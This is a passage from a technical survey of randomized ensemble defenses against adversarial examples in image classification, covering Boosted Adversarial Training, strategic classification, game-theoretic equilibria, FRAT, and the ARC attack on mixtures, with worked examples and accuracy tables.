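Randomizing can reduce errors when the penalty for altering an input is higher. If each alteration carries a penalty of 0.6, attacking the mixture earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the attacker doesn't attack and causes no errors. Against a classifier chosen in advance, the attacker still causes 50 errors and earns 0.4 from each. Randomizing therefore protects inputs when it makes an attack unprofitable, which requires an attacker who cares about the penalty.

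In the bell-curve example, the result reverses against a free attacker. The mixture's adversarial risk is 31.1%, compared with 30.9% for h₁ alone. The attacker now moves positive inputs from between 0.5 and 1 into the strip, because even a 10% chance of causing an error makes the move worthwhile.

The theorem therefore does not show that a mixture can have a lower adversarial risk than every deterministic classifier, since adversarial risk does not penalize alterations within the budget. Later work shows that with two classes and unpenalized alterations, for every randomized classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. Pinot and colleagues also left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomize.

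### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues turned the construction into a training procedure, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT):

1. Train a network h₁ by adversarial training, using PGD with 20 steps and a maximum-norm budget of 0.031.
2. Attack h₁ on the training pictures and save the altered pictures.
3. Train a second network h₂ on the saved pictures in the ordinary way, without further attacks.
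4. For each new input, draw h₁ with probability 0.8 and h₂ with probability 0.2.

Pinot and colleagues chose the weights by trying a range of values. (In the paper, α is the weight of h₁ in the theorem but the weight of h₂ in BAT.) The mixture can include more than two networks. Each new network trains on attacks against the current mixture, and the earlier weights are scaled down so that the total stays at 1. For example, adding a third network with weight 0.2 to a mixture weighted 0.8 and 0.2 would leave the first two with 0.64 and 0.16. Choosing the weights then takes a lot of computation, because each candidate value requires retraining every network from the third onward. They tested only the two-network version.

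All the networks were 28-layer WideResNets, a standard design for image recognition, trained without data augmentation. Pinot and colleagues tested them with adaptive PGD in the maximum norm and with an adaptive version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest harmful alteration in the Euclidean norm. Both attacks ran for 100 steps. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and under each attack.

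| Dataset and training | Unaltered | PGD, 0.031 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.4 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.6 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83% | 42% | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, BAT | 80% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 58% | 26% | 38% | 29% | 22% |
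| CIFAR-100, BAT | 56% | 40% | 45% | 41% | 38% |

BAT lost two or three points of accuracy on unaltered images but gained 13 points under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, its advantage on CIFAR-10 grew with the attack budget, from zero at 0.4 to 18 points at 0.8.

Part of the 13-point gain comes from the choice of h₁. During adversarial training, Pinot and colleagues could keep the version of the network that was most accurate on unaltered pictures or the one that was most accurate under attack. The baseline in the table is the first version, which scores 42% under PGD. The BAT mixture contains the second, which scores 46% alone. Adding h₂ to the second version raised its accuracy under PGD to 55%, and adding an h₂ to the baseline raised it to 52%.

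The attacks had more serious weaknesses. If the Carlini–Wagner attack found an alteration larger than the budget, Pinot and colleagues discarded it and counted the unaltered picture, even though a smaller harmful alteration might have existed. For adaptive PGD, they averaged the two networks' raw class scores and followed the gradient of the resulting loss, rather than averaging the two losses. Raw scores from separately trained networks can differ greatly in size, so one network can dominate the average. They noticed this problem and, in the Carlini–Wagner tests, also tried averaging the losses, keeping whichever alteration did more damage.

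They also ran the recommended checks. They started PGD from three random points and kept the worst result, and doubling the number of steps to 200 changed nothing. Larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero, which they took as evidence against gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients. BAT passed these checks. But in 2022 Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked a BAT mixture of smaller networks with a method designed for mixtures, and the mixture's measured robust accuracy fell from 61.1% to 40.7%, below that of a single adversarially trained network.

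Pinot and colleagues write that their theorem ensures BAT is at least as good as its first classifier, but the theorem does not cover these experiments. It requires a penalty, and when λ = 0 no weights meet its conditions. It also assumes two classes, while the datasets have 10 and 100, and it requires h₂ to be an exact best response, which a network trained on a finite set of altered images only approximates. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm has no certified accuracy. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag derived limits on how much a mixture of given classifiers can gain.

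### People who pay to change their features

A cost for changing an input is easier to justify when the input describes a person. Loan applicants can open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores, and students can retake admission tests. In the study of such behavior, called strategic classification, a decision maker publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their features if the better chance of acceptance outweighs the cost.

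*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example in which randomizing improves accuracy. Half the applicants are unqualified and have feature value 1, and the other half are qualified and have value 2. Changing a 1 into a 2 costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. If the decision maker accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant makes the change and is accepted, so accuracy is 50%. Accepting everyone or no one also gives 50%. But if the decision maker accepts every 2 and half of the 1s, the change raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so nobody changes and accuracy is 75%.

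The gain from randomizing depends on the cost of changing, as in Pinot and colleagues' theorem. If the change costs c, the decision maker must accept 1s with probability 1−c to stop people changing, and accuracy is (1+c)/2. At zero cost that is 50%, the same as without randomizing. Randomizing is unnecessary if the decision maker can set a high enough threshold. In another of their examples, applicants have scores from 1 to 100, qualified ones score at least 50, and raising a score by three points costs as much as acceptance is worth. Requiring a score of 52 then gives perfect accuracy, although applicants with 50 or 51 must bear the cost of raising their scores.

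In the version where randomizing wins, the decision maker has a reason to break the promise to randomize. Once nobody has changed their features, accepting exactly the 2s would be perfectly accurate. Braverman and Garg prove that, with a single feature and regular costs, this incentive exists whenever a randomized classifier is more accurate than every deterministic one. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player facing a fair coin does equally well with heads, tails or a toss, so gains nothing by choosing a side instead of tossing. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may forbid treating identical applicants differently.

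Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, remove the restriction to one feature. In their model the decision maker draws a new classifier for each person, who knows the probabilities but not the draw. As in the adversarial game, the best randomized classifier can't be worse than the best deterministic one. They state that it is strictly better under two conditions:

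- the best deterministic classifier still makes some errors;
- at least two deterministic classifiers are equally good, and no way of changing features is a best response to both.

They expect the second condition to hold when features are redundant, so that different classifiers rely on different features and gaming both is harder than gaming one. In the proof, a fair coin toss chooses between the two classifiers. Whatever people do, there is at least one classifier to which their behavior is not a best response, and Geary and Gouk conclude that this classifier makes fewer errors than it would if people responded to it alone.

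That last step is sound if the best response to a classifier is also the one that causes it the most errors, as in the adversarial game. But qualified applicants change their features too, and their changes can make the decisions more accurate. Suppose a bank can choose between two rules, one that accepts holders of certificate A and one that accepts holders of certificate B. Of 100 applicants, 90 are qualified and hold neither certificate, and either one would cost them 0.6 of what the loan is worth to them. The other 10 are unqualified and hold both. Under either rule alone, the qualified applicants get the certificate they need, and the bank makes 10 errors. Both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold. If the bank instead picks a rule by tossing a fair coin for each applicant, a certificate gives only a 50% chance of a loan, so none of the 90 buys a certificate. The bank then rejects all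 of them and still accepts the 10 unqualified applicants. No other weighting of the two rules brings the errors below 10. Their theorem therefore also needs the condition that changes to features hurt the classifier.

With that condition, the result is closer to matching pennies than to Pinot and colleagues' theorem. Geary and Gouk compare the mixture only with deterministic classifiers from the same family, and one outside that family might do better. Pinot and colleagues compare theirs with almost every deterministic classifier, which is why they need the penalty.

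Hiding the draw from the people being classified can also backfire. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a learner who classifies people one after another and updates the classifier along the way. They cite an earlier result that a learner who hides the draw may make more mistakes than the best fixed classifier, by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of people. A learner who reveals the draw before people respond can avoid this. In one of their algorithms, the learner gathers information by sometimes using a classifier that accepts everyone, so nobody has a reason to change their features and the learner sees the true ones. But they also prove that, over long sequences, randomized learners can't beat the known lower bound on mistakes for deterministic learners if some classifier in the family makes no mistakes.

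If people see the draw before they respond, a mixture can't be more accurate than its best member, just as it can't against an attacker who predicts the draw. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) randomize under this condition to improve fairness. With one fixed threshold, two applicants with nearly equal scores can fare very differently, because reaching the threshold is just worth the cost for one and not for the other. Spreading the threshold over a range makes expected outcomes and costs change gradually with the score. Zuo and Khalili choose the most accurate distribution of thresholds that meets a given fairness requirement, whose error is at least that of the best single threshold.

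## 2021: equilibria when both sides randomize

In 2021 Meunier and colleagues, including Pinot, answered the open question about an equilibrium in which both sides randomize, for an attacker who can alter inputs within the budget without penalty. They proved that the duality gap is zero, so the defender can always get as close to an equilibrium as it likes. They also gave algorithms for finding the best mixture and tested one on photographs, where it gained a little over one percentage point.

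### Three points on a line

In their example, half of all inputs are labeled negative and lie at 0. The other half are labeled positive and split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. f₁ classifies inputs left of −1/2 as positive and all others as negative, while f₂ classifies inputs right of 1/2 as positive and all others as negative. Without an attacker, f₁ misses only the positive inputs at +1 and f₂ misses only those at −1, so each has an error of 1/4.

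Under attack, f₁ and f₂ each have an adversarial risk of 1. Against f₁, the attacker moves the positive inputs at −1 to 0, where f₁ outputs "negative", and the negative inputs from 0 to −1, where f₁ outputs "positive". The attacker leaves the positive inputs at +1 unchanged because f₁ already misclassifies them. The attack on f₂ is the mirror image.

Now suppose the defender draws f₁ with probability p and f₂ with probability 1−p. The attacker can still move every positive input to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. For a negative input, the attacker has to choose a side, since moving it to −1 fools only f₁ and moving it to +1 fools only f₂. The risk is therefore

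$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\max(p,\,1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. At p = 0.7 it is 0.85.

An attacker who always moves the negative inputs to +1 also causes an error of 3/4 against the fair-coin mixture. But a defender who knows this can reduce the error to 1/2 by switching to f₁ alone, which classifies +1 as negative. The table shows the error for each pair of deterministic choices, with all positive inputs at 0.

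| Attacker moves negative inputs to | Defender uses f₁ | Defender uses f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| +1 | 1/2 | 1 |

This is matching pennies played over the negative inputs only. If the attacker also tosses a fair coin for each negative input, the error is 3/4 whichever classifier the defender uses, and neither side gains by deviating. This is a mixed equilibrium only if the defender is limited to f₁ and f₂, because a classifier that answers "negative" everywhere has a risk of only 1/2.

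### Attacks as distributions

An attacker who sees the mixture before moving doesn't need to randomize, but an attacker who commits first does. In the line example, the most that a fixed attack can guarantee is an error of 1/2, while the coin toss guarantees 3/4. To handle such attackers, Meunier and colleagues describe an attack by the distribution of inputs that it produces. Let P be the original distribution of labeled inputs. The attacker may choose any distribution Q in the set

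$$\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)=\{Q:\ \text{some plan turns } P \text{ into } Q,\ \text{moving each input by at most } \varepsilon \text{ and keeping its label}\}.$$

A plan lists how much probability goes from each original input to each altered one. It may split the probability at a single input among several destinations, as the coin toss does with the negative inputs at 0. Pydi and Jog had proposed a similar attacker in 2020, but technical problems kept them from linking it to the usual adversarial risk. Meunier and colleagues prove that, for any mixture, the risk under the worst distribution in the set equals the adversarial risk.

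The proof needs two properties of this set. The first is that it is convex, meaning that an attacker who can produce two distributions can also produce any weighted average of them by choosing at random between the two attacks. The set of distributions that deterministic attacks can produce isn't convex. If every input is at 0, averaging "move 0 to −1" with "move 0 to +1" puts half the inputs at each end, but a deterministic attack has to move them all to the same point.

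The set is also compact, which means roughly that a sequence of ever better attacks must approach a permitted one. Each input moves by at most ε, so an attack can't move probability arbitrarily far away, and a limit of plans that stay within the budget also stays within it. This step assumes that every closed ball in the input space is compact, which holds for photographs and any other input with a fixed number of numerical features.

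### Why the gap closes

The expected loss is linear in the defender's probabilities and linear in the attacker's distribution. This is enough for a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which requires a convex set of strategies on both sides but a compact one on only one side. The attacker's set is compact, so the defender's base classifiers can be almost any collection. For a mixture μ that draws classifier θ, and a loss l, the result is

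$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[l(\theta,(x,y))\big]=\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[l(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

The left side is the lowest adversarial risk that mixtures can reach, and the right side is the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee without seeing the defense. The theorem holds for any number of classes and any distribution of inputs, under three assumptions about the loss:

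- it is measurable and never negative;
- it never exceeds some fixed bound M;
- for each classifier it is upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that wherever the loss jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump.

The error count satisfies the last assumption if the classifier's score varies continuously with the input and a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Neural networks with continuous activation functions meet the continuity condition. The theorem therefore applies directly to errors, without a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy.

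### Approximate and exact equilibria

The attacker always has an optimal strategy, because its set of strategies is compact, but the defender may not. Meunier and colleagues show that for any δ > 0 there is a δ-approximate equilibrium, in which the attacker plays optimally and the risk of the defender's mixture is within δ of the lowest possible. An exact equilibrium exists only if some mixture actually reaches the lowest risk.

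A small example shows how the defender can have no best strategy. Suppose the defender can choose only a cutoff c between −3 and 1 and answers "positive" above it. Half the inputs are positive and lie at 1, and the other half are negative and spread evenly from −3 to 0. The attacker can again move inputs by up to 1. It can bring the positive inputs down to 0, so the cutoff should be below 0, but a lower cutoff lets the attacker push more negative inputs above it. The risk is 0.183 at c = −0.1 and 0.168 at c = −0.01, and it approaches 1/6 as c approaches 0 from below. At c = 0 the altered positive inputs land exactly on the boundary and count as errors, so the risk jumps to 2/3. Any cutoff just below 0 can therefore be improved by moving it closer to 0. Choosing the cutoff at random doesn't help, because the same alterations are the worst ones against every cutoff.

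Meunier and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the classifier's parameters, meaning that it takes the lower value at any jump. The error count usually isn't lower semicontinuous, because a score can reach the decision boundary as the parameters vary, and counting that case as an error gives the higher value. If the set of classifiers is finite, no parameters vary continuously, so an exact equilibrium always exists.

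### What the theorem leaves open

Meunier and colleagues write that their result "suggests that playing randomized strategies for the classifier could substantially improve robustness". The theorem alone doesn't support this. It shows that the defender's best randomized risk equals the risk the attacker can guarantee, but not how much higher the best deterministic risk is, if at all. It was already clear without the theorem that the deterministic risk is at least as high.

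Once the attacker fixes a distribution, a mixture's error is an average over its members, so the best single classifier does as well as any mixture. The error the attacker can guarantee is therefore the same whether or not the defender may randomize. Together with the theorem, this means a mixture can beat the best single base classifier exactly when a defender limited to single classifiers faces a duality gap, and the gain equals the gap. In the line example, the gap is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

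The gap is zero in other cases, as in the bell-curve example with free alterations or when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues also prove that a deterministic defender faces no gap if the parameter set is convex and the loss is convex in the parameters. They consider the result of limited use because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count under attack. They say that necessary and sufficient conditions for needing randomization "are still to be established".

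### Weighting a fixed set of classifiers

If the defender already has L trained classifiers, the only thing left to choose is their probabilities. The adversarial risk is a convex function of these, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck. The oracle algorithm of Meunier and colleagues starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Find the worst alteration of every training input against the current mixture.
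2. Measure each classifier's loss on the altered inputs.
3. Lower each probability in proportion to that classifier's loss, then return to the nearest set of probabilities that sum to 1.

In the line example, suppose the current probabilities are 0.7 for f₁ and 0.3 for f₂. The attacker moves the negative inputs to −1, which gives f₁ a loss of 1 and f₂ a loss of 1/2. With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities drop to 0.6 and 0.25. Adding 0.075 to each makes them sum to 1 again, giving 0.675 and 0.325. Further rounds move the probabilities toward 1/2 each.

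After T rounds with a suitable step size, the best mixture found so far exceeds the lowest possible risk on the training inputs by at most

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where δ is the error in the measured losses that comes from an imperfect attack. For ten classifiers, a loss between 0 and 1 and a perfect attack, this bound guarantees a risk within 0.05 of the best after 16,000 rounds and within 0.01 after 400,000.

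The algorithm is called an oracle algorithm because it assumes a procedure that finds near-worst alterations. Finding them is NP-hard in general, even for an equal mixture of linear classifiers. In that case, finding the alteration that fools the most members is the same problem as finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on a set of points, where the points are the members' weight vectors and the classifier is the alteration. In practice δ is unknown. A weak attack makes it large, and the algorithm then settles on probabilities that look good only against that attack.

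A second version avoids the exact search by making the attacker choose at random and penalizing it for straying far from a uniform choice. The worst-case loss for an input becomes a smoothed maximum over m randomly sampled alterations u₁, …, u_m,

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(\bar l(u_j)/\alpha\big)\Big),$$

where l̄ is the mixture's average loss and α now sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1% of the permitted alterations cause an error half the time and the rest cause none. The true maximum is 0.5. With many samples, the formula gives about 0.09 at α = 0.1 and about 0.45 at α = 0.01. A small α is therefore necessary, but the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^{M/α}. For M = 1 this is about 22,000 at α = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ at α = 0.01, so the guarantee is empty where the approximation is good.

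Meunier and colleagues tried both versions on a two-dimensional variant of the line example, with a cloud of negative points in the middle and a positive cloud on each side. They drew ten random linear classifiers, none of which can separate the middle cloud from both others. Once the Euclidean budget exceeded 2, the best mixture of the ten had a strictly lower risk than the best single one. The comparison doesn't include a classifier with two boundaries, which could enclose the middle cloud.

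*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the game finite by listing existing attacks and existing defenses. It fills in a table like the one for the line example and solves it by linear programming, which takes polynomial time. The resulting probabilities are optimal against the listed attacks, but an attacker who uses an unlisted attack may do better.

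### Training the networks together

Reweighting can't help if all the classifiers share the same weaknesses, so Meunier and colleagues also trained them against each other's failures. For each batch of images, their procedure attacks the current mixture with adaptive PGD and updates one randomly chosen network on the altered images. It also adjusts the mixture's probabilities at intervals. Unlike in BAT, every network keeps changing throughout training. With a single network, the procedure is ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it reaches an equilibrium.

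Meunier and colleagues trained one to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. They tested them with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, adapted to follow the loss averaged over the members. Every mixture beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Compared with training one network, training took about four times as long with two members, eight times with three and twelve times with four. They say that the amount of computation the experiments required made it difficult to draw precise conclusions.

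The way they chose the final networks adds to the uncertainty. They ran each setup twice and kept the better run, and within a run they kept the version that was most robust to 20-step PGD on the test images. For a mixture of five networks, this was the version from epoch 198, near the end of training. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps, its accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 47.6% for the version from epoch 101. This 2.3-point gap between two versions of one mixture is larger than the gain of just over a point that they report for mixing.

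### An algorithm with a convergence proof

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, set out to replace the heuristic with a method that provably approaches an equilibrium. (They are a different team from the Xie and colleagues who proposed random resizing in 2017.) Their algorithm is Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT). It keeps a mixture of M networks, each with a probability, and in every round it does the following:

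1. Each network takes a gradient step that lowers its loss on the altered inputs.
2. Each probability is multiplied by exp(−η′ × the network's average loss), and all are rescaled to sum to 1.
3. The attacker draws new alterations at random, favoring those with a high loss.

If two networks start with equal probabilities and have average losses of 1 and 1.5, then with η′ = 1 the new probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The attacker samples using projected Langevin sampling, which is PGD with random noise added at each step. It therefore takes about as much computation as PGD.

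In the theoretical version of the algorithm, the attacker responds to the average of all the defender's past mixtures, and the output is also an average over time. Averaging helps prevent the two sides from endlessly adapting to each other, as Dalvi and colleagues saw with spammer and filter. In the photograph experiments, however, Xie and colleagues had the attacker respond only to the current mixture, to save memory and computation.

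They prove that an idealized version converges. It runs in continuous time and replaces the M networks with a distribution over all possible parameter settings. Its distance from equilibrium, measured by how much the two sides could gain by deviating, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the running time. The proof requires a bounded, smooth loss, which excludes the error count, and a starting distribution that gives some probability to every region of the parameter space.

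The proof also requires the networks' parameters to move at a speed proportional to 1/T², where T is the length of the run, so their total movement is only about 1/T. In the idealized version, the defender therefore improves almost entirely by shifting probability among existing networks. A real mixture of two to four networks starts with random parameters, and nearly all its improvement must come from changing them, so the proof has little bearing on how FRAT performs in practice. *MAT* (2023), which applies another mixed-strategy method to fine-tuning, acknowledges a similar limit. Its algorithm converges to an equilibrium in theory, but the two sides' distributions have no explicit formula, so the equilibrium can't be found directly in practice.

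Xie and colleagues compared FRAT with adversarial training, BAT and the heuristic of Meunier and colleagues, all on ResNet-18. They attacked with AutoPGD, adapted to mixtures, using either the cross-entropy loss or the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. DLR compares the network's raw class scores. In the table, "both" means accuracy under the two attacks combined.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | Cross-entropy attack | DLR attack | Both | CIFAR-100, both |
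|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one network | 80.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| BAT, two networks | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Meunier and colleagues, two networks | 79.6% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Meunier and colleagues, four networks | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| FRAT, two networks | 81.1% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 23.9% |
| FRAT, four networks | 81.6% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% | 25.5% |

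Under the cross-entropy attack, BAT does best, beating a single network by 3.6 points. Under the DLR attack, it falls 2.9 points behind. Xie and colleagues attribute this to BAT's training, which uses cross-entropy to generate the altered pictures. When both attacks count, the mixtures of Meunier and colleagues also lose their advantage on CIFAR-10, ending 0.3 points below a single network, but they keep a lead of up to one point on CIFAR-100.

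FRAT does best under every attack except the cross-entropy one, where BAT does best. With four networks, FRAT gains 1.8 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Each training step on CIFAR-10 took 3.19 seconds, compared with 0.72 for a single network. Xie and colleagues used accuracy on the attacked test images to decide when to lower the learning rate, so the test images influenced training.

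They also repeated the two-dimensional experiment with 20 linear classifiers. FRAT had the highest accuracy, with a large lead at budgets above 2.5. The two algorithms that only reweight fixed classifiers did much worse than the rest. Their results also varied widely between runs, depending on which classifiers they started with. The heuristic of Meunier and colleagues was slightly worse than a single adversarially trained classifier over a wide range of budgets.

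All of these results on photographs come from attacks designed for a single network and then adapted to mixtures. Xie and colleagues did not test FRAT against the attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed specifically for mixtures in 2022.

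## 2022: attacks designed for mixtures

In 2022 two groups independently found that adaptive PGD, which averages over a mixture's members, had greatly overstated BAT's robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag explained why this attack fails and built a new one, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the quantity that the attack averages. In both sets of tests, BAT was less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

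### Where the average loss is highest

Suppose a mixture draws one of two linear classifiers with equal probability, and both label an input correctly. Each has a straight boundary at distance 0.8 from the input, and the shortest paths to the two boundaries point in directions 120 degrees apart. The attacker may move the input by up to 1 in the Euclidean norm, which is enough to cross either boundary but not both, because the lines meet at distance 1.6. The best attack fools one classifier, so the mixture errs half the time.

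Adaptive PGD instead searches for the input with the highest average loss. Let m be the input's distance to a member's boundary, negative once the input has crossed it. If the weight vectors have length 1, the logistic loss (the two-class cross-entropy) is log(1 + e^(−m)).

| Alteration of length 1 | Loss of f₁ | Loss of f₂ | Average loss | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the boundary of f₁ | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1/2 |
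| Along the bisector of the two directions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The average loss is highest on the bisector, where the input is still 0.3 short of both boundaries and both members answer correctly. The logistic loss rises smoothly as the input approaches and crosses a boundary, whereas the error count changes only at the crossing. If adaptive PGD runs long enough, it ends on the bisector from almost any starting point, so the mixture looks safe at this input.

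The outcome also depends on the size of the classifiers' scores. Multiplying both classifiers' scores by ten would not change any labels, but the average loss would become 1.06 for the straight attack and 0.05 on the bisector, so the better attack would now have the higher loss. How robust a mixture looks under adaptive PGD therefore depends partly on how confident its members are.

### Two theorems about adaptive PGD

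Dbouk and Shanbhag analyzed mixtures of linear classifiers with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Member i has the weight vector wᵢ, and the defender draws it with probability αᵢ. The gradient of the average loss is then

$$g=-y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,\qquad 0<\lambda_i<1,$$

where λᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the wrong class. A weighted sum of weight vectors is itself a weight vector. Their first theorem therefore states that every step of adaptive PGD equals a step of ordinary PGD against one "auxiliary" linear classifier. That classifier changes from step to step as the λᵢ change, and it need not belong to the mixture. In the 120-degree example both λᵢ start at 0.31, so the auxiliary classifier's boundary lies across the bisector, and the attack goes toward a boundary that no member has.

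Training can exploit this flaw, even unintentionally. Some methods push the members' gradients apart to make the members diverse. The gradients then tend to cancel in the weighted sum, so accuracy measured with adaptive PGD can rise even though the mixture is no harder to fool.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's second theorem concerns consistency. They call an attack consistent if it finds a harmful alteration whenever one exists within the budget and every member labels the input correctly. Adaptive PGD is not consistent. In their counterexample, the input lies midway between two parallel boundaries, and moving it far enough toward either one fools one member. The two gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the attack never moves the input.

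One failure is enough to prove the theorem, but the proof assumes a starting point exactly midway between the boundaries. From any other point, the gradient pushes the input toward the nearer boundary, and a random start would almost never land on the midline. The 120-degree case is a stronger objection to adaptive PGD because restarts don't help there.

### Averaging probabilities instead of scores

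Pinot and colleagues had averaged the networks' raw class scores, which they considered more efficient than averaging the losses. Zhang and colleagues objected that the mixture's error is an average over the members' answers, so an attack should average something closer to answers. They converted each network's scores to probabilities first. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that member i gives to the correct class of the altered input, the attack raises

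$$-\log\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(y).$$

Attacking the average probability instead of the average loss changes which member the attack concentrates on. Suppose a mixture has two equally likely linear members, with two classes and weight vectors of equal length. The attack has already fooled one member, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, while the other still gives it 0.9. The gradient of the average loss weights each member by 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the member's probability for the correct class, so the member that already errs gets about ten times more weight. The gradient of the average probability weights each member by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the member that is still correct gets about nine times more weight.

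Zhang and colleagues trained a BAT mixture of nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It classified 79.08% of unaltered pictures correctly, 60.72% under the attack of Pinot and colleagues, and 37.37% under the new attack. A single adversarially trained network of the same design scored 45.08% under 20-step PGD. The mixture scored 54.60% on pictures altered to fool only its first network, so ignoring the second network was a stronger attack than averaging the two networks' scores, as Pinot and colleagues had done.

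An attack that averages probabilities has no guarantee either. In the 120-degree example, the average probability of a wrong answer is 0.43 on the bisector, where both members are right, and 0.38 for the straight attack, so this attack would also end on the bisector.

### How ARC works

ARC differs from adaptive PGD in two ways. It aims at one member at a time, and it checks the mixture's actual error probability before it keeps a change. For linear classifiers it starts with no alteration (δ = 0) and goes through the members once, from the most to the least probable:

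1. Compute the distance ζ from the original input to the member's boundary and the unit direction g that leads there fastest.
2. Add a multiple β of g to the current alteration δ, and rescale the result to the full budget ε.
3. Keep the new alteration if the mixture's expected accuracy on it is no higher than before.

In formulas, for a member with weight vector w and the Euclidean norm, the candidate is

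$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\delta+\beta g}{\|\delta+\beta g\|},\qquad \beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-\zeta}\left|\frac{y\,w^{\top}\delta}{\|w\|}+\zeta\right|+\rho.$$

This β applies when the boundary is within reach (ζ < ε). The constant ρ is small and positive (0.05ε in the paper's experiments). The rescaling in step 2 shrinks the part of the alteration that points toward the boundary, and β is just large enough that the candidate still crosses the boundary, whatever the earlier alteration was.

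In the 120-degree example, ARC first moves the input straight across the boundary of f₁. For f₂ the formula gives β = 6.55. The rescaled candidate reaches 0.99 in the direction of f₂, past its boundary at 0.8, but is no longer across the boundary of f₁. The candidate therefore fools f₂ instead of f₁, and the error probability stays at 1/2, the highest possible. ARC keeps the candidate because it accepts ties.

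Neural networks have curved boundaries and usually more than two classes, so ARC replaces each network by a linear approximation around the current point. If the network's current answer is class m, ARC computes for every other class j the difference in scores, h_j, and the difference in gradients, v_j. The estimated distance to the boundary with class j is

$$\zeta_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\|v_j\|},$$

and the attack goes toward the nearest one. A linear approximation is good only nearby, so each local step has a maximum length η, and ARC repeats the pass over all members for a set number of rounds. After each step it returns to the permitted region and applies the same acceptance rule. The rule matters for members that already err, since their nearest boundary may lead back to the correct class.

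Comparing all classes is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, the full search took 50 minutes for the 10,000 test images. Limiting the search to the four highest-scoring alternatives cut the time to under 4 minutes and changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers with two classes. If a harmful alteration exists, at least one member's boundary must be less than ε from the input. When ARC reaches that member, either it has already fooled another member, or the choice of β ensures that the candidate fools this one. The acceptance rule then prevents the expected accuracy from rising again. The proof also implies that the final error probability is at least the probability of choosing the most likely member that the attacker could fool alone.

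With ten equally likely members, however, that is only 0.1, even if some alteration fools all ten. The theorem guarantees nothing for neural networks, though ARC's figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### BAT under ARC

For each test, Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained a network that served as both the baseline and the first member of the BAT mixture. They chose the mixture weights that gave the highest accuracy under adaptive PGD and used the same weights for ARC. The first network's weight was about 0.9. The table shows robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm (4/255 for ImageNet). The first five rows are different networks on CIFAR-10. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

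| Network and dataset | Adversarial training alone, PGD | BAT, adaptive PGD | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
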